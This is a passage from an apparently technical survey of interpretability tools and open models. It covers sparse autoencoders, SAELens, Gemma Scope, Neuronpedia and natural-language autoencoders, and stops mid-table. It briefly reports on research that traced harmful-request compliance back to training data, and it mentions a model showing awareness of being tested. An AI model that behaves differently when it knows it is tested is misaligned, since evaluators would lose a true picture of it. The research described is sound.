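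Other researchers have tried to find the post-training examples behind a behaviour. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests during training on preferred and rejected answers. Goodfire used probes to flag the examples responsible, and retraining without them significantly reduced the behaviour. However, Goodfire was evaluating its own method, and an Alignment Forum post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, gives reason for caution. The post tested four families of attribution methods on OLMo by removing the top-scoring examples and retraining. For broad behaviours learned from example answers, this often did worse than removing examples at random. The two results concern different kinds of training and different behaviours, so both could be right. Researchers can only find out whether a flagged example matters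 by retraining without it, which requires the data.

### What Gemma, Llama and Qwen leave out

Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are open-weight models with undisclosed training data. Researchers can patch, steer and probe them as freely as they can Olmo, and can compare a base model with its chat version if the developer released both. Alibaba did not release a base model for Qwen 3 32B. Public sparse autoencoders exist for some of these models.

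Undisclosed training data can also undermine experiments on a model's finished weights. Ettinger and colleagues describe studies that train open-weight models to reason by rewarding correct answers. If the test questions were in the training data, a meaningless reward can work as well as a real one, because the model only has to recall what it has seen. Ai2 therefore released versions of Olmo 3 for this kind of research and checked their reinforcement-learning data for overlap with the data from earlier training stages.

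At 32 billion parameters, fully open models are no longer much less capable than other models. In Ettinger and colleagues' own tests, Olmo 3.1 Think scores 78.1 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 70.9 for Qwen 3. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Olmo scores 83.3 and Qwen 90.2. Fully open models are also getting bigger. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports on K2 Horizon, a set of six models released in September 2026 with intermediate checkpoints. The largest has 375 billion parameters.

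### Models trained to have small circuits

OpenAI researchers instead trained models designed to be easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so each component connects to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers pruned a sparse model and a dense model with similar loss down to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Disabling only the parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the model wasn't also doing the same job.

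*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models studied, including Pythia-70M.

These sparse models are useful for testing interpretability methods, because a method that can't recover a small, clean circuit probably won't recover a tangled one. They are less informative about how existing models work, because a dense model may solve the same task differently. To connect the two kinds of model, the OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, using linear maps called "bridges" to convert activations between them. The training let a run switch from one model's layers to the other's and still predict text well. This shows that the activations can be translated, but the dense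 model could still compute them in a different way.

### Pythia's age, and Olmicro

Pythia is now a poor stand-in for current models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, points out that its largest model scores around chance on MMLU and can read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Ai2 designed Olmicro as a modern equivalent:

| | Pythia | Olmo 3 | Olmicro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 14 million to 12 billion | 7 and 32 billion | 275 million to 2.7 billion |
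| Training tokens | 300 billion | about 6 trillion | 0.6 to 5.3 trillion |
| Longest input, in tokens | 2,048 | about 65,000 | about 64,000 |
| Post-trained versions | no | yes | no |

Olmicro comes with 1,707 checkpoints, but it is less controlled than Pythia. Its larger models train on more text, so comparing the finished models mixes the effects of size and data. Four fifths of its layers are recurrent and have no ordinary attention weights, which makes much of the existing work on attention heads hard to repeat.

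Findings from Pythia may carry over to current models, but nobody has established this for most of them. The timings come from one dataset and one training recipe. The evidence on seeds covers models only up to 410 million parameters, and the retraining experiments on induction heads only up to 160 million. Pythia can't be used to study behaviour it lacks, such as the awareness of being tested that Read and colleagues found in Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models.

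## SAELens, Gemma Scope and public sparse dictionaries

Even a model release that includes the training data and every checkpoint doesn't list the concepts the model represents. To get such a list, researchers usually use a sparse dictionary, which has to be trained separately for each location in each model. One GPU is enough to train a dictionary for a single location in a small model, but covering every layer of a larger model takes a company's budget, so many researchers download dictionaries that others have trained.

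### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The first step is to choose a place, such as the residual stream after GPT-2 Small's eighth layer. For each token, the stream there is a vector $x$ of 768 numbers. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the two halves of a sparse autoencoder as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

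The encoder computes one number for each latent, and $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by that latent's direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction. Training adjusts both halves to reduce a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

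The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, an SAE with thousands of latents could reconstruct $x$ exactly by using some of them as a new set of coordinates, and none of them would have to correspond to a concept.

Early SAEs used a ReLU for $\sigma$, which sets negative numbers to zero, and an L1 penalty, $S = \sum_i |f_i|$. The penalty grows with both the number of active latents and their size, so the SAE learns to underestimate how strongly a latent is present. Newer designs control the number of active latents, called L0, more directly. The table uses invented numbers to show what each rule does to four latents on two tokens.

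| Rule | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any rule | 5.0, 3.0, 2.0, 0.2 | 1.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 |
| ReLU | 5.0, 3.0, 2.0, 0.2 | 1.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5.0, 3.0, 0, 0 | 1.0, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 5.0, 3.0, 2.0, 0 | 1.0, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.5, 4.0, 1.0, 0.1 | 5.0, 0, 2.0, 0.2 | 1.0, 0, 0, 0 |

**TopK** keeps the $k$ largest values for each token, so it needs no penalty term. Its drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, regardless of how much information the token carries.

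**BatchTopK** keeps the largest values across a whole batch, with an average of $k$ per token, so here token A gets three latents and token B gets one. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Bussmann, Leask and Nanda found that this consistently reconstructed activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK. Once the dictionary is trained, a sentence's latents shouldn't depend on what else is in the batch, so training also records the smallest value that is usually kept. According to *An Introduction to SAEs and their Variants for Mech Interp*, this value then serves as a fixed threshold.

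**JumpReLU** learns a separate threshold for each latent. It passes values above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero, and its penalty is $\lambda$ times L0, the number of active latents. A tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't change which latents are active, so the ordinary gradient is zero. DeepMind's method instead estimates a gradient from values very close to the threshold. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* suggests that most people outside the companies chose BatchTopK because it was much easier to train. The post recommends a variant from Anthropic that makes JumpReLU easier to train too.

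**Matryoshka** training changes the reconstruction error and can be combined with the other rules. With 16,384 latents, for example, the loss might include the errors from using only the first 4,096, the first 8,192, and all of them. Because the first group has to reconstruct reasonably well alone, it tends to learn common, general concepts. This is meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on examples that a narrower latent already covers. A latent for animals might not fire on "dog" because there is a separate latent for dogs. Training takes longer, and SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* warns against making the first group very small, which worsens another fault, feature hedging.

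### Why libraries stream activations

Suppose the GPT-2 SAE has 24,576 latents, or 32 for each of the 768 numbers in the stream. The encoder and the decoder each have 768 × 24,576 weights, or about 37.7 million in total. That is nearly a third as many as GPT-2 Small has, but the SAE still fits easily on one GPU.

The training data are much bigger. At four bytes per number, the activations for 300 million tokens take up 300,000,000 × 768 × 4 bytes, or about 0.92 terabytes. Storing all 13 states of the residual stream would take about 12 terabytes, even though GPT-2 Small is a tiny model.

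Most libraries therefore stream the activations. They run the language model on some text, shuffle the activations in a buffer, and draw training batches from it. As the buffer empties, they run the model on more text. A buffer of a million GPT-2 activations takes only about 3 gigabytes. Shuffling matters because consecutive activations come from the same document, and a batch taken from one article about football would push every latent towards football.

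The disadvantage is that the language model has to run again for every new training run, which is wasteful when training dozens of SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to train many SAEs on the same activations, so they stored the activations on disk. They calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. But the activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in Gemma 2 9B filled about 100 tebibytes, and a single training run had to read more than a gibibyte per second to avoid waiting for data.

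### SAELens, dictionary_learning and Sparsify

Researchers without DeepMind's systems can use three open libraries for this work. SAELens, by Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin, has the widest range, covering all the designs above and several others. It usually trains on activations from TransformerLens but also accepts Hugging Face models. It streams activations by default and can store them for people who plan many runs. During training it reports L0, reconstruction error and the number of dead latents (those that never fire).

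ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, reproduces the readme of dictionary_learning, which Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen and Aaron Mueller built on nnsight. Karvonen recommends it to people who want to invent new kinds of SAE, because a new one fits in a single file of about 350 lines. It has eight tested designs and works with SAEBench, a shared set of tests. The first announcement, *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, also describes experimental "MLP stretchers", which did the same job as transcoders.

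EleutherAI's Sparsify has few options and trains TopK SAEs and transcoders on Hugging Face models. According to *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, it never stores activations on disk. This lets it handle very large models and datasets, but trying out different settings is slower than with stored activations. OpenMOSS, the group behind a collection of SAEs for Llama, also has its own library. The configuration in *Train SAEs* has an input hook point and an output hook point, and the library trains an SAE if they are the same and a transcoder if they differ.

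For someone who only wants to use dictionaries, SAELens is the most convenient of these. It loads DeepMind's as well as its own, and accepts loaders for other formats:

```python
import sae_lens

place = "layer_12/width_16k/canonical"
sae = sae_lens.SAE.from_pretrained(
    sae_id=place, release="gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical")

latents = sae.encode(x)        # x has shape (..., 2304)
rebuilt = sae.decode(latents)
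```

The activations `x` can come from TransformerLens, nnsight or a plain PyTorch hook. SAELens accepts any tensor whose last dimension is 2,304, including one from the wrong layer.

Publishing a dictionary takes one function call, which uploads the weights to Hugging Face with a `cfg.json` file of the training settings. SAELens's suggested folder name is the hook point, so that users know where in the model the dictionary belongs.

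### What the usual scores measure

Trainers normally report three numbers. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average. Delta loss is the rise in the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

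Delta loss better indicates whether the missing part matters to the model. Bloom's early public SAEs for GPT-2 Small, described in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, gave losses between 3.3 and 3.6, depending on the layer, compared with 3.3 for the unmodified model. A rise of 0.3 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about a quarter. L0 in that set ranged from 5 in the first layer to 70 in the ninth SAE.

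Allowing more active latents almost always improves the reconstruction, but it gives researchers more latents to examine for each token. None of the three numbers measures whether the latents correspond to concepts. Lieberum and colleagues say there is no consensus on a reliable measure of quality, and DeepMind's paper on the next release repeats this.

### Gemma Scope

DeepMind released Gemma Scope in August 2024 because training a full set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was too expensive for most academics. At every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, it covers the attention heads' outputs, the MLP's output, and the residual stream after the MLP. For Gemma 2 27B, it covers only the residual stream at three layers. Nearly all the SAEs were trained on activations from base models, with a few trained on the 9B chat model. The release also includes one set of transcoders for the 2B model.

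This comes to more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents, or more than 2,000 SAEs if versions with different sparsity are counted separately. The project used over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of disk space, roughly 24,000 times as much as the GPT-2 example above.

Lieberum and colleagues report several weaknesses:

- Residual-stream SAEs raise the model's loss more than attention or MLP SAEs do. Everything that later layers receive passes through the stream, whereas one MLP adds only a small part to it.
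- Of the kinds of text they tested, the SAEs did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection, probably because the training text was mostly English. They did best on formulaic mathematics problems.
- A cluster of latents fires on a very large share of tokens, which makes it hard for any of them to represent a specific concept.
- Wider SAEs reconstruct better, but they may use the extra latents to split a concept into finer pieces or to memorise common combinations, instead of finding concepts the narrow SAE missed.

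The Gemma Scope paper also tests base-model SAEs on the 9B chat model. They increased the loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model did, but the results for fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) were less encouraging. The paper speculates that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds a few new ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, base-model SAEs could miss the features that researchers studying refusals or flattery need.

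### Gemma Scope 2

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to the base and chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has SAEs at the same three places and a transcoder, in widths of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, with targets of about 10 and 100 active latents. Four layers in each model have a wider selection, including residual-stream SAEs with about a million latents.

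For the chat models, McDougall and colleagues started from the base-model SAEs and continued training them on conversations. The user prompts came from two public datasets, and the matching Gemma model generated the replies. Starting from the base SAEs makes it easier to compare a latent before and after chat training.

All the dictionaries use JumpReLU with Matryoshka training. The sparsity penalty grows with the square of the distance between L0 and a target, so the trainers can choose the sparsity in advance. A second penalty discourages latents from firing too often. By making it strong, the trainers could eliminate every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens, which addresses a weakness of the first release.

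The new kinds of dictionary are meant for tracing computation across layers. A **skip-transcoder** is a transcoder with an extra matrix that connects its input directly to its output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

Some of an MLP's computation is nearly linear, such as rotating information from one direction to another. $W_{\text{skip}}$ can handle that part and leave the latents for the rest. Adding it improved FVU at the same L0 in both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders, as one would expect with more parameters. But anything passing through $W_{\text{skip}}$ bypasses the latents, so a researcher can't read it as a list of concepts.

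A **crosscoder** reconstructs activations from several places in a model at once. Gemma Scope 2's crosscoders cover the residual stream at four layers, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. Each latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer and later ones. One latent can therefore represent a concept that persists through the model, whereas four separate SAEs would each learn their own copy.

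A **cross-layer transcoder** (CLT) does the same for MLPs. Each latent reads the input to one MLP and helps predict the output of that MLP and all later ones. This takes a lot of computation because a 26-layer model has 351 pairs of reading and writing layers, compared with 26 for ordinary transcoders, and each pair needs its own decoder weights. McDougall and colleagues released CLTs only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models. To save time, they built the multi-layer dictionaries from trained single-layer ones, skipping latents that closely matched one already chosen from an earlier layer.

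Most of the evaluation results are plotted as curves, with few headline numbers. Residual-stream SAEs again raised the loss most. The interpretability test had a language model explain each latent from examples, then use that explanation to predict which new texts would activate the latent. Frequently active latents scored slightly worse. In the 1-billion-parameter model, wider SAEs and higher L0 improved reconstruction without much effect on these scores, so there is little reason to choose the sparsest version in the hope that it will be easier to interpret.

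McDougall and colleagues also built attribution graphs, which estimate how latents affect each other and the output. CLTs needed fewer latents than single-layer transcoders to account for a given share of the total influence, and skip connections helped both. They show this comparison for only one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", so it isn't clear how large the advantage would be on other prompts.

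Google DeepMind had already lowered the priority of basic SAE research when it published *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. The announcement recommends residual-stream SAEs with 262,000 latents and medium L0 for finding or steering a behaviour. For attribution graphs, it recommends the skip-transcoders that cover every layer, probably in the 16,000 width because larger graphs quickly become computationally demanding.

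Users should check example code before copying it. The loading code on Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page for the 4-billion-parameter chat model specifies layer 12 from the four-layer set. According to McDougall and colleagues, that model's four layers are 9, 17, 22 and 29, and layer 12 belongs to the 12-billion-parameter model's set.

### Dictionaries for Llama and Qwen

Other groups have published similar collections. *Llama Scope* (2024) has 256 dictionaries for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the model's 32 layers has three kinds of SAE and a transcoder, all in two widths of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents.

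In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team released SAEs for seven models, including two mixture-of-experts models with up to 35 billion parameters. The SAEs cover only the residual stream, and the team presents them as tools for developing models. In one example, a Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by how active they were during the answer, found one for Chinese text, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. The team chose this example, so it doesn't show how often the method would work.

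*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs for Qwen3 chat models, trained on public text, and compares the main collections:

| Collection | Models | Places | Rule | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B, mostly base | residual stream, attention, MLP; transcoders for 2B | JumpReLU | Google's own |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and chat | residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders, multi-layer | JumpReLU | Google's own, plus chats |
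| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, base | residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | TopK | SlimPajama (public) |
| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, six of them base | residual stream | TopK | Alibaba's own |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | Qwen3 chat models | residual stream, attention, MLP | JumpReLU | FineWeb-Edu (public) |

Outsiders could retrain only Llama Scope and the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs on their original training text. With the others, a researcher who finds a strange latent can't search the training text to see where it came from.

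### What a user inherits

Downloading a dictionary saves the cost of training, but it also settles several choices that affect the results.

With Qwen-Scope, a researcher can see that a concept is in the residual stream at layer 20, but there is no dictionary for the attention layer or MLP that might have written it. A dictionary also needs activations from the exact point in the model where it was trained. Gemma Scope's MLP SAEs expect the output after Gemma 2's extra normalisation step, so nnterp's `mlps_output` is the wrong input for them. For TransformerLens models, SAELens often recommends training with the centring of writing weights switched off, and researchers can check `cfg.json` to see which setting a dictionary's makers used.

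A narrow SAE might have one latent for legal language where a wide one has separate latents for contracts, court rulings and patents, and neither set is the correct one. A researcher who finds no feature for patents in a model may have used a dictionary that was too narrow. DeepMind released SAEs for the same layers with widths from 16,000 to 524,000 latents so that people could check how much a finding depends on width.

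Lieberum and colleagues left out the beginning-of-text token when they collected activations to train Gemma Scope, so users should leave it out too. The Qwen Team discarded activations of extreme size, which occur most often at the first token, but doesn't give the cut-off.

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights learn partly different latents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this mismatch can be worst for the latents that look most important. They trained five TopK SAEs for each of ten models and ranked the latents by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 latents had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

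They trace this to massive activations, a few entries of the residual stream that become so large at certain tokens that most of the variance lies along a single direction. TopK doesn't penalise large values, so an SAE can build that direction from several latents whose other components cancel out, and each run finds a different combination. Removing one of these latents breaks the cancellation and harms the model's performance, which makes the latent look important.

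The same direction inflates the reconstruction score. In GPT-2 it holds about 97% of the variance, and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly. If the SAE misses 14% of the remaining 3%, the overall FVU is 0.03 × 0.14, or about 0.4%. The SAE then appears to explain 99.6% of the variance, even though its error outside this direction is more than thirty times the overall FVU. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the dominant direction.

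Delisle and Tan checked released dictionaries for this second problem by dividing the error outside the dominant direction by the overall error. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, so their scores are fair. The ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen-Scope on unfiltered text. Qwen-Scope's ratio fell to about 1.03 after they removed extremely large activations, which made up about 0.8% of the total. Cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median size gave much the same result. Anyone using Qwen-Scope should therefore filter activations as its makers did.

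Delisle and Tan's seed results come from SAEs they trained on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, while Gemma Scope's were trained on at least 4 billion tokens. The two Gemma 2 models they tested didn't have the problem. The finding is therefore a reason for caution with TopK dictionaries on other models, but it doesn't show that the public collections are unreliable. It does complicate SAELens's recommendation to train BatchTopK or JumpReLU SAEs instead of the original L1 design, which it labels "legacy". In Delisle and Tan's comparison, 95% to 100% of the top 50 latents from L1 SAEs recurred in another run for every model, compared with 17.5% for BatchTopK on GPT-2. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK raised its recurrence rate on GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1%.

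Someone who downloads a dictionary can't change how it was trained, but can exclude latents that align with the dominant direction from the ranking. In Delisle and Tan's tests, this excluded at most 4% of latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred across seeds. Gemma Scope 2 also includes extra seeds for one combination of width and sparsity at the four selected layers, so users can check whether a given latent recurs there.

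## Neuronpedia and the visual interfaces before it

The latents in a downloaded dictionary are numbered but not labeled. To find the texts that show what each one represents, somebody has to run the model over millions of tokens and store the results for every latent. Johnny Lin's free website, Neuronpedia, has these results for tens of millions of latents, so people can look them up without writing code or paying for a GPU.

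### Images, attention patterns and the first dashboards

Google researchers released Lucid in 2018 for studying vision models. To show what a neuron responds to, Lucid starts from random noise and calculates how to change each pixel to make the neuron more active. It changes the pixels slightly and repeats this hundreds of times. This alone tends to produce something like television static, which activates the neuron but means nothing to a person. Lucid therefore shifts, rotates and rescales the image between steps, so that only patterns that activate the neuron despite these changes build up. The result might be a picture full of curves or dogs' snouts. In 2020 OpenAI published Microscope, a website that catalogued such images for the neurons of eight vision models, so researchers could look up a neuron and share a link to it.

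The method is hard to apply to language models because a token can't change slightly in the way a pixel can. Most interfaces for language models show real text instead. CircuitsVis, by Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda, draws attention patterns inside a notebook. With the model and cache from the TransformerLens example, two lines are enough:

```python
import circuitsvis as cv
cv.attention.attention_patterns(
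    tokens=model.to_str_tokens(clean),
    attention=cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern"][0])
```

CircuitsVis draws a small grid for each of the 12 heads in GPT-2's sixth layer, and hovering over a token shows which earlier tokens a head attends to. In the sentence about Mary and John, an induction head at the second "John" would attend to "went", the token after the first "John". The grids cover only one prompt, so they can't show whether a head behaves differently on other text.

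Anthropic built the first widely copied interface for SAE latents. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) included a browser with a dashboard for each feature of a one-layer transformer. Callum McDougall reproduced the dashboards in an open-source library, SAE Vis, which Neuronpedia then used for its pages.

### From a game to a research platform

Lin started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for GPT-2 Small's neurons. In the original pitch, *Neuronpedia*, Lin called the project a "Wikipedia for neurons". In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) recalls combining data and code from OpenAI with data from Neuroscope, Nanda's collection of texts that strongly activate neurons. The site then became a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players read the texts that most strongly activated a neuron and wrote explanations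 of it. They submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

But the game served only one narrow research question. In early 2024 Lin closed it and, with direction from Joseph Bloom, rebuilt the site for SAE research. *Announcing Neuronpedia* explains that SAEs and their data were scattered and in very different formats, which made them hard to compare. The new site gave every latent its own page and link. In March 2024 the site added an API so programs could use the data too.

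Lin published Neuronpedia's code in March 2025, with over four terabytes of data. Researchers can now run a private copy containing dictionaries they haven't released, or replace one part, such as the server that runs the models. They can also add their own methods to the public site, whereas before they had to wait for Neuronpedia's small team to do it.

### Reading a feature page

Two latents illustrate the main elements of a page. The first, latent 21474 in an SAE for layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, seems to be about Star Wars. The second is labeled "documentation links and related topics".

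The top activating texts are short excerpts in which the latent is most active, with the relevant tokens highlighted. They come from a fixed sample that differs between dictionaries. Neuronpedia used 16,384 excerpts of 128 tokens from the Pile for one set of Gemma 2 transcoders, and 238,145 conversations and excerpts of up to 512 tokens for a set of Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. A latent for something rare in the sample may have few good examples, or misleading ones.

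Activation density is the share of tokens on which a latent is active. The documentation latent has a density of 0.006%. In a sample of 16,384 excerpts of 128 tokens each, a latent with that density would fire about 126 times.

The page also lists the output tokens that the latent promotes and suppresses most. The calculation is the logit lens applied to the latent's decoder direction $d$:

$$\text{direct effect on the logits} = W_U\,d$$

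The documentation latent promotes "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", and suppresses "documentation" and "official" in several languages. It may fire just after a mention of official documentation and help to predict the headings that follow, which the label alone wouldn't suggest. However, the calculation skips all the layers after the latent, so it is least informative for latents early in the model.

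The label is normally an explanation written by a language model, which the page lists. Users can vote on the explanation, write their own or generate another. Some explanations have a score of up to 100, and clicking on the score shows the details of the scoring. Many have no score. For example, the page for a Gemma 3 latent labeled "URLs starting with ://www" shows "No Scores".

The live test runs the model on any text the user types and shows where the latent fires. *Announcing Neuronpedia* gives the example of a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine, where both names activate the Star Wars latent. Users can also steer the model with the latent while it writes an answer, choosing the strength, the random seed and the temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. One striking answer is weak evidence, since another seed could give a different one.

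### How a language model writes and scores a label

The usual method comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives texts with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 receives the explanation and some texts without the activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
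3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Stronger explainer models got higher average scores, and asking GPT-4 to come up with counterexamples and then revise its explanation also helped. GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those written by people.

The score depends heavily on which texts the scorer uses. Lin noticed while running the game that it often ignored context. If a neuron fires on "cat" only after a colour, "the word 'cat'" could still beat the more accurate explanation. Invented numbers show how the texts contribute to this:

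| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "the word 'cat'" | Predicted from "'cat' after a colour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" in "blue cat" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "cat" in "white cat" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "ran" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "wall" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "cat" in "my cat" | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| "cat" in "the cat" | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Both explanations have a correlation of 1 on the first four tokens, but the vaguer one falls to 0.5 when all six are included. The neuron doesn't fire on the last two tokens, so its top texts never include them, and a few random texts probably won't either. The players' victories over GPT-4 therefore show that they were good at earning this score, but not necessarily at explaining neurons.

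Neuronpedia now has several explainers. One of them, *np_max-act-logits*, gives a language model 24 tokens around each maximum activation and the ten output tokens the latent most promotes. If a latent fires because of something 50 tokens earlier, the cause is missing from that excerpt. Because the model is also given output tokens, its label may describe what the latent promotes instead of what activates it. A newer explainer uses shorter instructions and relies more on the model's capability. In November 2025 Neuronpedia used it to replace many of the Gemma Scope labels, so a paper that cites a latent should give its index as well as its label.

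Cost is another constraint. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that dictionaries for models such as Llama 3.1 405B could contain hundreds of millions or even billions of latents. Scoring a label usually costs more than writing it, which helps explain why so many labels have no score.

### Scale, and three tools added in 2026

Neuronpedia covered 11 models in March 2025. It now lists about 40, which it runs on interp-engine, and has more than five terabytes of data. It has over 64 million latents from Gemma Scope 2 alone, but its search covers 50 million latents and vectors, according to the home page. A public dictionary may therefore have a latent for a concept even if the search doesn't find one. The site also hosts attribution graphs and pages for 8.6 million MLP neurons. Three tools from Anthropic arrived in 2026, and none requires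 the user to start from an SAE latent.

**Natural Language Autoencoders** (NLAs) describe an activation in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA's text suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

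NLA training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't require the text to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs often invent details, though usually on the right theme, and that claims are more likely to be true if they recur across neighbouring tokens. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this weakness on Qwen2.5-7B. NLA training normally begins with Claude's guesses about what a model is thinking as it reads a text. The researchers instead asked Claude for false statements. The resulting NLA's claims about the text were false or implausible 99.3% of the time, but it still explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for a normal NLA. Even in the normal NLA, only 7.6% of claims were plausible by the end of training, down from 21% before the reconstruction stage.

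That is a small model with little training data, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 did better. About 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, but only 24% of its claims about details were. Neuronpedia's first two hosted NLAs, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, may perform anywhere in this range. Their output is useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers have to test with other methods.

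In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) also tried passing SAE latents to the verbaliser and sometimes got reasonable labels. This could be cheaper than generating labels with a large commercial model, but they call the experiment "super unscientific" and don't know why it works.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) does for attention heads roughly what a feature page does for latents. It shows the texts where a head's attention is strongest and the tokens the head connects, and ranks heads by measures such as how much they behave like induction heads. The open-source release left out the option to type in a custom sentence. Neuronpedia began hosting the tool in June for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, and added custom text input in July.

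The July update also corrected how the site numbered full-attention layers in Qwen 3.5 and 3.6. Only every fourth layer in these models uses full attention. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) had counted 192 heads in the smallest Qwen 3.5 model, with eight in each of its 24 layers. The count should be 48, because only six layers use full attention. Anyone who noted the location of a Qwen head in June will need to look it up again.

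The **Jacobian Lens** gives a ranked list of words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ changes the final layer's stream at the same position and later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer, $J_\ell$, and read an activation $h$ as

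$$\mathrm{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,h)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The matrix is meant to correct for how representations change between layers. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) gives an example in which a Qwen model answers a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The top word inside the model is "spiders", which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

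The lens can only name concepts that are single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues find its output mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. A post titled *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2. By July, Neuronpedia hosted the lens for 12 models and offered fitted matrices for 36. It announced an improved version, J++ Lens, in October.

### When the top examples mislead

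Most people judge a latent by its top texts, which can make it look cleaner than it is. Suppose that a latent fires on 126 tokens in the dashboard's sample, as in this invented example:

| Activation | Tokens | Tokens about Star Wars |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 20 | 20 |
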